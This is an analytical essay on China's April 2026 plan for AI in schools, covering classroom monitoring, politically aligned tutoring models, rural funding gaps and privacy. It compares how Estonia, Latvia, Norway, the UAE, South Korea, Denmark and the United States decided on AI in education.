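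Selwyn's warning applies less to CSET. In 2018 reporters were generalising from single schools, whereas in April 2026 five central bodies included the analysis of classroom teaching in a national plan. The plan is good evidence of what the government intends, but not of how many schools have the equipment.

Selwyn also thought Western readers were missing similar developments at home. American companies were selling facial recognition to schools, and parents in many Western countries were giving their children smartwatches to track them. He wanted people to ask the same questions about Chinese and Western tools, though he did not consider the Chinese ones harmless.

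### Raised heads at Nanjing University

A dispute in November 2026 produced better evidence than the pilot schools, although it concerned a university. Nanjing University had spent about 31.5 million yuan on a "smart classroom" system for 113 rooms, or roughly 280,000 yuan ($40,000) a room. The Paper, a Shanghai news site, reported that the tender documents specified a system that would recognize faces, count students automatically and calculate the "heads-up rate", the share of students with their heads raised.

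A screenshot from the system then spread online. According to *Translations* (2026) by China Digital Times, a site that archives and translates Chinese online writing, it showed that 95 of the 159 students expected in a lecture hall were present and 70 had arrived late. The heads-up rate was 92.63 per cent, which works out at 88 raised heads. The site also mentions reports that the system can flag "sensitive words" in class discussions.

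Some of the sharpest criticism came from within China. The blogger Ye Kefei argued that the software cannot detect whether students are paying attention, because a student looking down may be reading a textbook and one looking up may be daydreaming. Students who know they are being monitored may also start to feign attention. Another writer accepted that attendance was a problem but objected that the university had not asked teachers and students for their consent.

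In its reply on 4 November, the university denied that attendance data would affect grades. It said that its system did not collect facial data or recognise faces "without authorisation", but did not explain whose authorisation would be enough. It also said that the system no longer counted raised heads, which suggests that it used to. The reply, as The Paper reported it, did not address sensitive words.

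Selwyn's caution applies to the screenshot but not to the tender. The university said an individual had captured the screenshot in May at its Suzhou campus, not in the newly equipped rooms. Nanjing was not alone. Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) reported that several universities had already introduced such systems, which measure attendance, raised heads and how full the front rows are.

The April plan probably did not cause any of this. If the Suzhou campus was already counting heads in May, it is unlikely to have bought the system because of a plan published only a month earlier. But the plan encourages schools to buy more tools for analysing lessons and does not limit what they may measure. At Nanjing, public anger restrained the system more than any clause in the plan did.

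### Political education on demand

Political education has long been compulsory in Chinese schools and is taught from state-approved textbooks. The April plan adds software to it, chiefly the political-education models in measure 6. Measure 10 puts the subject first among the fields for which the state will organise national collections of training data. It also calls for stronger "value alignment" in the AI models that the state develops for each stage of education.

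In AI research, alignment usually means getting a model to behave as people intend. Any parent would want some of this, such as a tutor that refuses to help a child hurt herself. In China, alignment also has a political meaning, because the rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Measure 16 adds a security review to ensure that the models' output is "positive, healthy, and oriented toward social good". A reviewer could use that wording to reject a chatbot for insulting children or for accurately describing the 1989 Tiananmen killings.

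Some of the content may be fairly ordinary. ChinaTalk describes an official guide for teachers, published in November 2025, that suggests using AI to recommend moral tales and to invent ethical dilemmas close to pupils' own lives. Teachers in many countries would recognise these exercises. The answers the software treats as correct matter more, but the ministries have not published them.

The larger change from a textbook is that a chatbot can keep a record. A pupil can doubt a paragraph in a political textbook without leaving a trace, but not if she asks a chatbot about it. The ministries do not say whether a child's political questions will go into her record, and a cautious child may decide not to ask.

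### What DeepSeek leaves out about Estonia

Neither ChinaTalk nor CSET tested a political-education model. The nearest evidence comes from Estonia, which has particular reasons to be wary. Staff at the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service questioned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about Estonia and its security for *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Distorts Perceptions*, a chapter of the agency's 2026 report.

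DeepSeek's answers became more evasive as the questions approached the present. It was fairly neutral about Estonia's return to independence in 1991, but mostly declined to discuss Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, who said in a 2023 interview that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law. Western chatbots described the interview and the Baltic states' reactions in detail. When asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, DeepSeek described good relations and mentioned no criticism.

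About 80 per cent of DeepSeek's answer about Russia's attack on Ukraine consisted of official Chinese positions, although the question had not mentioned China. When the agency asked whether Russia had committed crimes in Bucha, the Ukrainian town from which reports and images of civilian deaths emerged after Russian troops left in 2022, DeepSeek said it could not answer.

The comparison with Western chatbots is convincing evidence that DeepSeek omits information. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service is less persuasive about the cause. It treats DeepSeek's use of "we" for the Chinese government as proof that the chatbot copies official statements, but a model trained on many such statements might write "we" without copying any particular one. The agency also doesn't say how many questions it asked or which version of the model it tested, so another tester could not repeat the work exactly.

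Why a model leaves out a fact matters less to a school than the omission itself. The problem would rarely affect a fractions tutor, but a pupil writing about Baltic security could miss an important fact without realising it. Under measure 15, China offers to share its education models with other countries, and small countries have fewer people to check them. An education ministry could still run a smaller version of the agency's test, asking each model a few hundred questions about the country's own history and politics before buying. Running a Chinese model on domestic servers would keep pupils' data in the country, but would not by itself restore the missing answers.

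### Paying for AI in village schools

Cameras and political chatbots are a concern only where schools can afford them. China Daily presented the April plan as a way to ensure "equal learning opportunities for all citizens". ChinaTalk doubts that it will do so, mainly because of how China pays for its schools. Local governments cover about 85 per cent of public spending on education, and poor counties have little to spend. AI software is harder for them to afford than a set of textbooks because they have to keep paying for subscriptions and technical support.

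Bengbu's contract is worth 1.586 billion yuan and covers 875 schools and 400,000 pupils. ChinaTalk puts the cost at roughly 800 yuan per pupil a year. At that price, covering China's almost 200 million primary and secondary pupils would cost nearly 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) a year, more than a quarter of iResearch's estimate of the country's total spending on digital education in 2025. A national buyer could probably negotiate a lower price, but the April plan contains no budget for it.

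Many schools also lack basic equipment. The government's standard is one computer for every 15 pupils, and a 2024 review of research found that rural areas were 8.5 million computers short. One school in Gansu reportedly spent two-thirds of its budget on internet fees. Shortages occur in cities too. At Mo Ziqing's school in Shenyang, a provincial capital, Xinhua found classrooms sharing "only a handful of tablets".

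Buying the equipment would not be enough. In the early 2000s, Chinese governments spent nearly 2 billion yuan on DVD players, satellite receivers and internet connections for rural pilot schools but left the schools to pay for training and maintenance, and much of the equipment fell into disuse. Making families pay has also caused problems. A middle school in Anhui charged 5,800 yuan for each tablet, and its principal lost the job as a result. In 2022 the education ministry banned schools from forcing parents to buy tablets.

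The software may also suit village schools poorly, because companies base much of it on lessons from elite city schools. Leo He, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution who worked for a non-profit in rural China from 2019 to 2023, told ChinaTalk about schools where one poorly qualified teacher teaches every subject to 20 pupils from ten grades. Such a teacher earns 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a month, so the cost of one smart classroom at Nanjing University would cover that salary for at least 11 years.

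Elsewhere the problem is overcrowding. ChinaTalk's *AI Education*, an earlier article, gives a national average of one primary teacher for every 16 pupils, close to the American figure. Yet the standard class size is 45, and some classes have 56 or more. Counties have closed small schools and sent the children to larger ones, so the average can include both nearly empty schools and very full ones.

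### Evidence from the countryside

Judging by the ministry's own figures, the effort was small before the April plan. Its 2025 white paper describes a project in which university staff and students taught rural pupils remotely. They provided just over 10,000 hours of lessons to 252 schools, or about 40 hours per school.

Independent evidence is scarce. Academics told ChinaTalk that fieldwork in rural schools has become very difficult, and the only teacher willing to talk to it worked at a prestigious international school. The teacher's account is first-hand, but he left in 2023, before many schools could have used chatbots.

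For *Revisiting Techno-Optimism*, which appeared in November 2025, Liu and Zhang of Anqing Normal University spent six months in three primary schools, one each in urban Shenzhen, suburban Anqing and rural Shangluo. They observed lessons and interviewed 15 pupils, five parents and five teachers. They concluded that policy favoured elite urban schools and that better-off families passed on their advantages, so AI lessons could widen existing gaps. They describe how this happens, but they studied only one school of each kind and so could not show how common it is.

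Rural schools also differ from one another. Feng, Wang and Li (2025) visited schools around Nanjing for China Youth Daily and reported that city children were clearly ahead in owning, using and understanding AI devices. They also met Zhang Zhiwei, an art teacher at a school beside a wholesale food market, where many parents work through the night. Zhang used AI to colour and animate a pupil's sketch of a whale, and the children then tried the software themselves. An interested teacher was able to give a good lesson with one program and no smart classroom.

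A ChinaTalk reader objected that the study had missed the main development, which is that Doubao is free, so a child in a mountain village has the same AI tutor as a child in a big city. Evidence from the county in central China that Strömberg and colleagues studied partly supports this. Most pupils there had taken up generative AI, but their exam scores fell. Free chatbots can give village children access to AI without help from the state, but they do not provide an adult who makes sure the children still do the work.

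### Toddlers, mothers and university places

ChinaTalk argues that AI in schools comes too late for many rural children, and cites a study that found developmental delays in 82 per cent of toddlers. The study, *Parenting quality and early childhood development* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), tested 760 children aged six months to three years from rural and migrant families. It measured their thinking, language, social and emotional skills, and movement.

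The researchers arrived at the 82 per cent by counting a child as delayed if her score on any of the four scales was at least one standard deviation below the average for healthy children. About 16 per cent of healthy children would fall that low on any given scale. If the scales were unrelated, half would do so on at least one of the four. The scales overlap, so the true share would be lower, but still well above zero. The researchers advise caution because no one has formally validated their cut-offs for rural China.

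The results are still worrying because more than half of the children were behind in thinking skills, and 29 per cent had a severe delay in at least one area. Wang and colleagues collected the data in 2016 and 2017, so the children were about nine to 13 in 2026, when many of them would have their first AI lessons. ChinaTalk also reports that only 31 per cent of families read to their children, but the survey covered only the previous three days, so the share who ever read to them is probably higher.

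ChinaTalk writes that over 95 per cent of 1,800 rural mothers wanted their child to go to college. The figure comes from *Invisible China*, its 2021 interview with the Stanford economist Scott Rozelle. Rozelle said his team had asked mothers of babies what they wanted for the child, and 1,750 of them, or 97 per cent, said college. He did not explain how the team chose the mothers, and the question was not about AI. The survey helps to explain why the party wants parents to see rural schools improving, but it measured mothers' hopes and is not evidence of what those schools deliver.

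Better lessons would not fulfil most of these hopes either. In 2025, 85 per cent of Shanghai pupils who took the university entrance exam got a place on a four-year course, compared with 32 per cent in Anhui. Universities reserve some places for local pupils and set their entry scores by rank. If an AI tutor raised every score in Anhui by 20 points, pupils there would know more, but the number of places would stay the same.

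### Safeguards that are hard to check

The promises in measure 16 on privacy, model security and devices are sensible, but an inspector would struggle to check a school against them. The ministries do not say what data schools may collect, how long they may keep it or whom a parent could complain to.

The privacy clause also covers only leaks, so a school that films pupils' faces in every lesson and stores the recordings securely for 12 years would not break it. Leaks are still a serious problem. ChinaTalk cites a survey from a journal under the education ministry, which found that at least 63 per cent of primary and secondary pupils had received spam calls because of leaked data. Repeating that survey in 2030 would be one simple way to see whether the clause had worked.

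More detailed rules exist outside the plan. A 2025 standard for pupils' data recommends that companies obtain a guardian's consent, state a purpose and delete data on request. ChinaTalk points out that the standard is voluntary and sets no maximum period for keeping data. But ChinaTalk is too dismissive of Chinese privacy law as a whole. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is binding, and it requires a parent's consent before anyone processes the data of a child under 14. This requirement is weak in practice because schools pressure parents to sign broad agreements, and a parent who fears annoying the school is unlikely to refuse.

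The security review would be easier to check if the ministries published its criteria and the list of models that failed. They have not committed to publishing either.

They also promise to prevent exam-driven "rat races", but continuous evaluation would give pupils more to compete over, as Ye argued about the heads-up rate. So would the AI content that Ningxia and Gansu plan for their entrance exams. Parents who can afford extra help will have one more subject to pay for. China's former tutoring companies turned to AI after the 2021 restrictions on human tutors, and they already sell it to families in the cities.

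## What other countries have decided about AI in their schools

Many countries had already decided about AI in their classrooms when Port predicted that China would force other countries to do so. Estonia, the United States, South Korea, Denmark, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore had all made national decisions before China's education ministry posted the April plan. Latvia and Norway made theirs in the ten weeks after it, and the politicians who announced those decisions gave reasons other than China.

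| Country | Decision | Date | Main reasons given | Is China among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | AI tools and training for upper-secondary schools | 25 February 2025 | Competitiveness, personalised learning, adapting schools to AI | No |
| United States | Federal task force, AI competition for pupils, partnerships with companies | 23 April 2025 | Keeping American leadership in AI, skills for work | Not in the order, but officials have since mentioned it |
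| South Korea | Parliament makes AI textbooks optional materials | 4 August 2025 | Weak evidence of benefit, screen time, a rushed launch | No |
| Denmark | Recommendations that encourage generative AI in primary and lower-secondary lessons | By 18 November 2025 | Supporting learning, teaching pupils to think critically about AI | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Ban on generative AI for pupils under 13 | By 14 February 2026 | Academic integrity, protecting pupils | No |
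| Latvia | National programme for AI in schools | 15 April 2026 | Skilled and responsible use by 2030 | No |
| Norway | No generative AI for most pupils in grades 1 to 7 | 19 June 2026 | Reading, writing and mathematics come first | No |

### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia, Port's country, had decided to bring AI into its schools almost 14 months before he spoke. President Alar Karis started AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), named after Tiger Leap, the programme that brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s. The original plan was to give 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers free access to leading AI applications from September 2025, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025).

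In the announcement, education minister Kristina Kallas said Estonia's economic competitiveness depended on preparing young people for AI, and Karis hoped to make Estonia "the world's smartest nation". The announcement does not mention China, and a country of 1.3 million people can worry about its economy without having a particular rival in mind.

Estonia's early aims also went beyond chatbots for pupils. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), a summary on the European Commission's education policy site, lists among them less paperwork for teachers and better decision-making tools for policymakers. Estonia therefore had some interest in all three uses of AI in the Chinese plan, although its work so far has concentrated on teaching.

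Estonian teachers could use premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from August 2025, and schools set up groups in which colleagues worked out together how to use them. Pupils had to wait until late January 2026 because schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until an amendment in December, according to *AI Leap*, a case study on Apolitical, a site for public servants.

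The pupils' app runs on ChatGPT, but OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu changed how it behaves. When a pupil requests an essay about Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes it, but the app first prompts the pupil to say what the essay is for and whether they are short of time. Its developers keep testing it against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it helps pupils plan, catch their own mistakes and explain their reasoning. The design resembles that of the guarded tutor in the Turkish trial, which prevented the harm of a plain chatbot but did not raise exam scores.

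Estonia has also gone further than China in protecting what pupils write. In *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Thian reports that Ivo Visak, head of the AI Leap Foundation, said a recent law treats a pupil's conversations with the app as private correspondence, so teachers cannot read them without the pupil's consent. Visak has noticed that pupils use chatbots rather like diaries, mixing schoolwork with personal matters, so the rule matters more than it would for a program that only marks sums.

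Estonia's pilot year cost €4 million, or about €160 for each of the roughly 24,900 pupils and teachers. That is more than ten times the cost per pupil of the Khan Academy programme in Tennessee, though the comparison is a little unfair because Estonia's figure also covers teacher training, research and start-up costs.

The education ministry and private sponsors are each meant to pay half. Markeviciute (2026) praised this arrangement in *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools* and recommended the programme to other European countries. But according to Ülemiste City, a business district in Tallinn whose developer gave €3,700, the state will keep paying only as long as the private sector considers the programme necessary and contributes its share. The foundation puts private support at "over €1 million" from more than 30 backers. Half of the budget would be €2 million,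 so either private support is well above €1 million or the sponsors' half includes something other than cash.

### Targets for use and satisfaction

In slides on its first year, TI-Hüpe published its targets beside its results, which few school technology programmes do. The figures below are for May 2026 and cover the ChatGPT tools.

| | Pupils | Pupil target | Teachers | Teacher target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
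| Schools with a contract | 130 (82%) | 80% | 154 (99%) | 75% |
| People invited | 19,674 (100%) | 75% | 5,174 (100%) | 75% |
| Accounts opened | 12,417 (62.4%) | 80% | 3,895 (75.3%) | 80% |
| Users in the month | 5,705 (45.9%) | 60% | 2,113 (54.2%) | 60% |

The foundation met its targets for contracts and invitations, which were largely administrative, but missed every target that depended on people choosing to use the tools. The percentages in the last row overstate use because they are shares of opened accounts. Of all the pupils with an invitation, 29 per cent used the app in May. Kallas said that month that about half of Estonia's 20,000 upper-secondary pupils were already using it, which is closer to the number with an account than to the number who used the app.

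Interest may have faded as the app spread. Apolitical reports that in March pupils had activated 7,700 accounts and just under half were in use each week. Two months later there were many more accounts, but fewer than half were in use even once a month. Either the pupils who joined later were less keen or some early users had stopped using it.

Pupils' opinions were lukewarm. In a spring survey of 182 pupils, overall satisfaction averaged 3.07, apparently out of five, against a target of 4.2. The statement that the app helps pupils learn better scored 3.21. The foundation also calculated a net promoter score, which is the share of people who would warmly recommend a product minus the share who would not. It wanted a score above zero and got −27.5. Since 20 per cent of pupils would warmly recommend the app, the share who would not must have been nearly half.

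The sample is small, about 1.5 per cent of the pupils with accounts, and the slides contain no explanation of how the foundation chose it. The gap of more than a full point in satisfaction is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could result from a skewed sample if annoyed pupils were more likely to answer.

Some pupils complained in writing that the app asks too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT is better. Others were confused that the app answers in Estonian by default when they are studying a foreign language. But one pupil liked that the app gives no answers in advance and compared it to an assistant teacher.

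The app exists to make pupils think by asking them questions. The foundation plans to make the app's behaviour more flexible in 2026/27. If that means fewer questions, satisfaction will probably rise, but the app will become more like the chatbots that do pupils' work for them, so satisfaction is a poor target.

Some of the low use comes from a lack of basic computer skills. A participant in AI Leap's programme for pupils visited five schools between February and April and interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that the biggest surprise was the gap between schools. In some of them, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. Grant, in *Estonia Is Fighting Brain Rot*, a Wall Street Journal newsletter, also mentions a group of pupils who hate AI and want nothing to do with it.

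Teachers were more positive. TI-Hüpe surveyed 880 of them in April and May, and over 90 per cent had used AI at work. They saved an average of 1.8 hours a week, less than half the lowest figure iFLYTEK gives for its assistant in China. AI had led 71 per cent to change the homework they set, up from 66 per cent in a survey of 1,117 teachers the previous autumn. Only 31 per cent had changed how they assess pupils, compared with 29 per cent in the autumn, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

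None of this shows whether pupils learned more. The University of Tartu is investigating this with Stanford University and OpenAI in a study of more than 9,000 pupils, and it planned to release first findings by the end of 2026. Apolitical calls the study a randomised trial but does not say what the comparison group does, which matters because the programme covered the whole country from the start. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in the result. Still, ministers in other countries who want evidence from a national programme will probably get it from Estonia sooner than from China.

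### Kallas on cognitive decline

Kallas gave her main argument in an interview published on 11 May 2026, a month after the April plan. She said governments that keep AI out of school risk "significant cognitive decline", because pupils will use it anyway (Politico, *Kristina Kallas*, 2026). She did not mention China.

Her first assumption is sound. Before the programme began, surveys found that between 64 and 90 per cent of Estonian pupils were using AI. Chounta (2026) reported to the European Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms* that 63.8 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 across the European Union used generative AI in 2025. The exam results from central China also support her view that unguided use can do serious damage.

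The weak point is the assumption that a school's AI will change what pupils do at home, where they can still use ordinary ChatGPT, which some pupils in the survey preferred. Kallas used a better approach in her own teaching at the University of Tartu, where she redesigned her assignments after finding that students were using AI to do them. Redesigning assignments protects learning whichever chatbot a student uses, and it doesn't require a national app, so a country that bans chatbots in lessons could do it too.

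She is more cautious than her best-known remark suggests. She told Politico that pupils need factual knowledge, literacy, numeracy and social skills before AI can help them, and that they should know by heart that the Second World War began in 1939. The Estonian Human Development Report's *Smart use of artificial intelligence requires human intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that schools must lay the foundations of thinking before introducing AI.

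Estonia has kept to that order so far. The programme expanded to vocational schools and new tenth-graders in the autumn of 2026, and the foundation plans to offer tools and training to up to 15,000 teachers in basic schools, which cover grades 1 to 9. Pupils in those schools do not get the app, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), although Visak admits that they already use AI on a massive scale. Some critics call this approach too hesitant, and Kallas's own reasoning about pupils who use AI anyway gives them some support.

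### Karis on a small language

Karis's own reason concerns the Estonian language more than China or homework. He told Davies, in *You shouldn't be scared of the unknown*, that Estonia is too small to build its own AI systems and must use other people's. If those systems work badly in Estonian, he said, young people will switch to English and begin "thinking in a foreign language". So Estonia has to help improve the models' Estonian.

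The app's rule of answering in Estonian deals with the switch to English but could make another problem worse. Ilona Tragel, a professor at the University of Tartu, warned in spring 2025 that AI often produces text with Estonian words but English sentence patterns, based on knowledge from English-language sources. People who read such text every day gradually start to find it normal, she said in ERR News' *How will Estonia's new AI initiative change schools?* The Institute of the Estonian Language now tests how well models handle the country's language and culture, which should at least show how large the problem is.

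Ethicists in Estonia also worry about dependence on a foreign supplier. A group at the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics examined the programme for the foundation and listed 12 risks. According to AI Leap's summary, these include a price rise that would strain the state budget, and an app controlled by an outside company that passes on values that conflict with Estonia's. Estonia's intelligence service had raised a similar concern about DeepSeek, but here the supplier is American. The group also warned that a home-built app might be worse and less secure, so switching supplier or going without one would carry risks too.

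### The objection on children's rights

The sharpest Estonian criticism appeared in the parliament's journal on 27 May 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026) argues that schools often adopt AI as a quick fix and give little weight to children's rights, views and real needs. It objects to systems that monitor, assess and shape pupils, because they can deepen inequality and make decisions that nobody can inspect. It calls for rules based on children's rights, careful risk assessment before adoption, and a much larger say for children. It concludes that schools should not be used to test unproven systems.

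The criticism about monitoring applies more to China's April plan than to Estonia's AI Leap, which does not grade pupils and keeps their conversations private. The rest of the criticism is harder for Estonia to dismiss.

The order of events supports the demand for an assessment before adoption. The Tartu ethicists began work on 22 January 2026, and pupils got the app at the end of that month. The group finished on 30 June, after the first school year had ended, and Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026) reported its conclusions in September. The assessment was useful, but it came too late to influence whether the first 20,000 pupils should have the app. Visak himself has compared the programme to building a plane while it is flying.

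Children did have some say. About 900 pupils tried the app between October and December 2025, before the national release, and liked being asked questions. From March to May the programme and two youth organisations held discussions with 950 pupils in 18 schools. The pupils most often stressed that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates, and wanted clear agreements about its use, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026). These discussions could influence later versions of the programme, but they took place more than a year after Karis announced it, so they do not answer the complaint that adults made the main decision without asking children.

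A defender of AI Leap could reply that companies with no duty to schools were already experimenting on pupils. That is a good argument for acting quickly, but it does not explain why the ethicists could not have started in the spring of 2025, before teachers had their accounts and almost a year before pupils got theirs.

### Latvia five days later

Latvia's timing comes closest to suggesting that China influenced another country's decision. The Latvian education ministry announced a national AI programme on 15 April 2026, five days after the Chinese ministry posted the April plan, and both set goals for 2030.

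The content of Latvia's programme suggests influences other than China's plan. According to *Latvia Launches National Artificial Intelligence Program in Schools*, an announcement by the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform on a European Commission site, education minister Dace Melbārde said that AI had been a priority since she took office, and that Latvia had drawn on international practice, neighbouring countries' experience and Latvian scientists' work. Estonia is the obvious candidate among those neighbours. The plans include a revised curriculum and AI infrastructure for the Latvian language, which no ministry could draw up in five days. Many government programmes end in 2030, so the shared end date is little evidence of Chinese influence.

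Latvia also chose a different method from Estonia's. It is starting with experts and a network of 20 schools, 15 general and five vocational, whose teachers will develop materials for other schools. This is slower than Estonia's approach of giving every pupil in two grades an account, but the ministry will be able to change its plans more easily.

### Bans for younger pupils

Norway went in the other direction on 19 June 2026, when Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced restrictions on generative AI in schools. Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) described them as a near ban for younger pupils, with limits for older ones. Norway's test scores had been falling, and the government had already banned smartphones in schools in 2024. Støre also thought previous governments had given digital media too much weight, according to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative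 AI tools in elementary schools*.

Headlines about Norway's restrictions, like those about China's "compulsory subject", make the measure sound stricter than it is. Norway's government told its education directorate to issue national recommendations, according to Universal-Sci's *Norway to restrict primary school pupils' use of AI*. Digital Watch's *Norway restricts generative AI use in primary schools* reports that pupils in grades 1 to 7 will "generally" not be allowed to use the tools for schoolwork, which leaves room for exceptions. Older pupils may try AI gradually if their teachers have enough training.

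The United Arab Emirates had set a similar limit four months earlier, when its education ministry prohibited generative AI for pupils under 13, according to Education Middle East's *UAE issues new AI guidelines for schools, use for under-13 students* (2026). Gulf News' *UAE sets strict new rules on generative AI in schools* reported that the ministry wanted to protect academic integrity and keep pupils safe. The same government has made AI a required school subject, which is consistent with the ban because a seven-year-old can learn what a chatbot is without using one.

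Norway and Estonia, which look like opposites in the foreign press, have AI policies for mostly different age groups. Norway restricts AI mainly for children up to about 13, while Estonia gives it to pupils of about 16 and over. China's 2025 guidelines bar primary pupils from using open-ended chatbots on their own. On young children, these three governments are closer to each other than to Singapore, which allows AI from the fourth year of primary school, when pupils are about ten, but with "low exposure" and close supervision by teachers. The Singapore Ministry of Education's *AI usage in schools* (2026) page includes a question from David Hoe, a member of parliament, who asked what that meant in practice and why it should start at that age.

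Denmark is the clearer exception. Its national agency for education encourages generative AI in primary and lower-secondary lessons, to support learning and to teach pupils to think critically about the tools, according to Eurydice's *Denmark* (2025). Danish and Norwegian ministers govern fairly similar schools and read much the same research, so the difference probably comes more from how they weigh uncertain risks than from anything that happened in China.

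### South Korea's retreat

South Korea had already tried something close to measure 12 of the April plan. In March 2025 it introduced digital textbooks with AI features for mathematics, English and computing in selected grades. The software was meant to adjust exercises to each pupil and show teachers where the class was struggling. The government had wanted every school to use the books, but after protests it let schools choose for the first year, and only about a third signed up.

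On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly changed the law to reclassify the products from official textbooks, which Korean schools must use, to supplementary materials, which are optional. Teachers and parents had complained about a rushed launch, more screen time and too little proof that the books worked. The change came two months after a new president, Lee Jae-myung, took office, so party politics also played a part.

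This episode is some evidence against Port's prediction that governments would find the results of a large national programme impossible to ignore. South Korea's result was very visible, yet China's ministries still included digital textbooks in their plan eight months later, and Latvia still launched its programme. However, the Korean government abandoned compulsory use before anyone had good evidence about learning, so other countries had a political failure to study rather than an educational one.

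### The federal push in the United States

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI education on 23 April 2025, almost a year before China's plan. It created a White House task force and a national AI challenge for pupils and teachers, and told federal agencies to seek partnerships with companies and use existing grants for AI training. It did not require any school to teach AI, since states and local districts decide what American schools teach. By the end of June 2025, more than 60 companies and other organisations had signed a White House pledge to support AI education.

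The order presents AI education as a way for the United States to remain a global leader in the technology. It does not mention China, but the agriculture secretary did at the White House meeting that September, and the order came a month after American media reported on Beijing's compulsory AI lessons. The evidence that China had some influence is stronger for the American decision than for any of the others. If so, the influence came from the wider Chinese programme, and the response was much weaker than talk of a race would suggest.

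### Four explanations compared

Rivalry with China therefore explains part of what the United States did but little of what happened elsewhere. Estonia and Latvia gave detailed reasons that would have been enough on their own, although governments do not always state their real motives and might prefer not to mention a rival. It is also hard to see how a wish to keep up with China would lead Norway to take AI away from most of its pupils.

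There is even less evidence that anyone is imitating China. None of these governments adopted a distinctive part of the Chinese programme, such as political-education models or the analysis of teachers' behaviour. In Europe, other countries are studying Estonia. Kallas told Politico that education ministers across the EU were very interested in its approach. The Baltic Times' *Kallas* (2025) reports that in October 2025 she invited the whole world to join in. The foundation hopes to have a model ready for other countries by 2027/28. Copying it may be difficult, as Emanuele Bardone of the University of Tartu argued in *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*, an episode of the podcast Education Technology Society. Few countries have only 156 upper-secondary schools and such long experience of public-private technology programmes.

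Pupils' use of chatbots at home is a much better supported explanation. Kallas, Visak and Karis all mention it, and it fits the timing, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and ministries usually need two or three years to produce a policy. But it can't be used to predict what a government will decide. Estonia chose to offer pupils a better chatbot because of this home use, while the same use gives Norway a reason to keep school as a place where children still do the work themselves. The explanation fits South Korea poorly, because its textbooks were a state project and Korean politicians were arguing about that project rather than ChatGPT.

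Technology companies' influence is clearer in how governments acted than in whether they acted. OpenAI has agreements to provide customised education chatbots to Estonia, Greece and Slovakia, and in January 2026 it began a programme offering such partnerships to governments generally. Google's charity gave €200,000 to a Latvian association that is helping with the national programme. Grant describes a race for a market that some analysts expect to reach tens of billions of dollars a year by 2030. A ministry that can get a tailored chatbot quickly and cheaply is more likely to choose that than to reduce class sizes or change how it examines students.

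In Estonia, business was involved from the beginning. Technology entrepreneurs, including Taavet Hinrikus and Jaan Tallinn, helped the president's digital council and the ministry develop AI Leap. The first announcement included praise from managers at OpenAI and Anthropic, while the ministry was still negotiating with both companies. Visak says the state had to begin steering because companies would otherwise do it. That is compatible with business's early involvement, since a government may act to limit companies' influence and still end up using their products.

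Eight months is a short time to judge a prediction about governments, and Port may yet be right about countries that have not decided. The prediction is most likely to hold for those that accept the courses and models China offers under measure 15. The April plan would matter to them more as a source of these materials than as an example.
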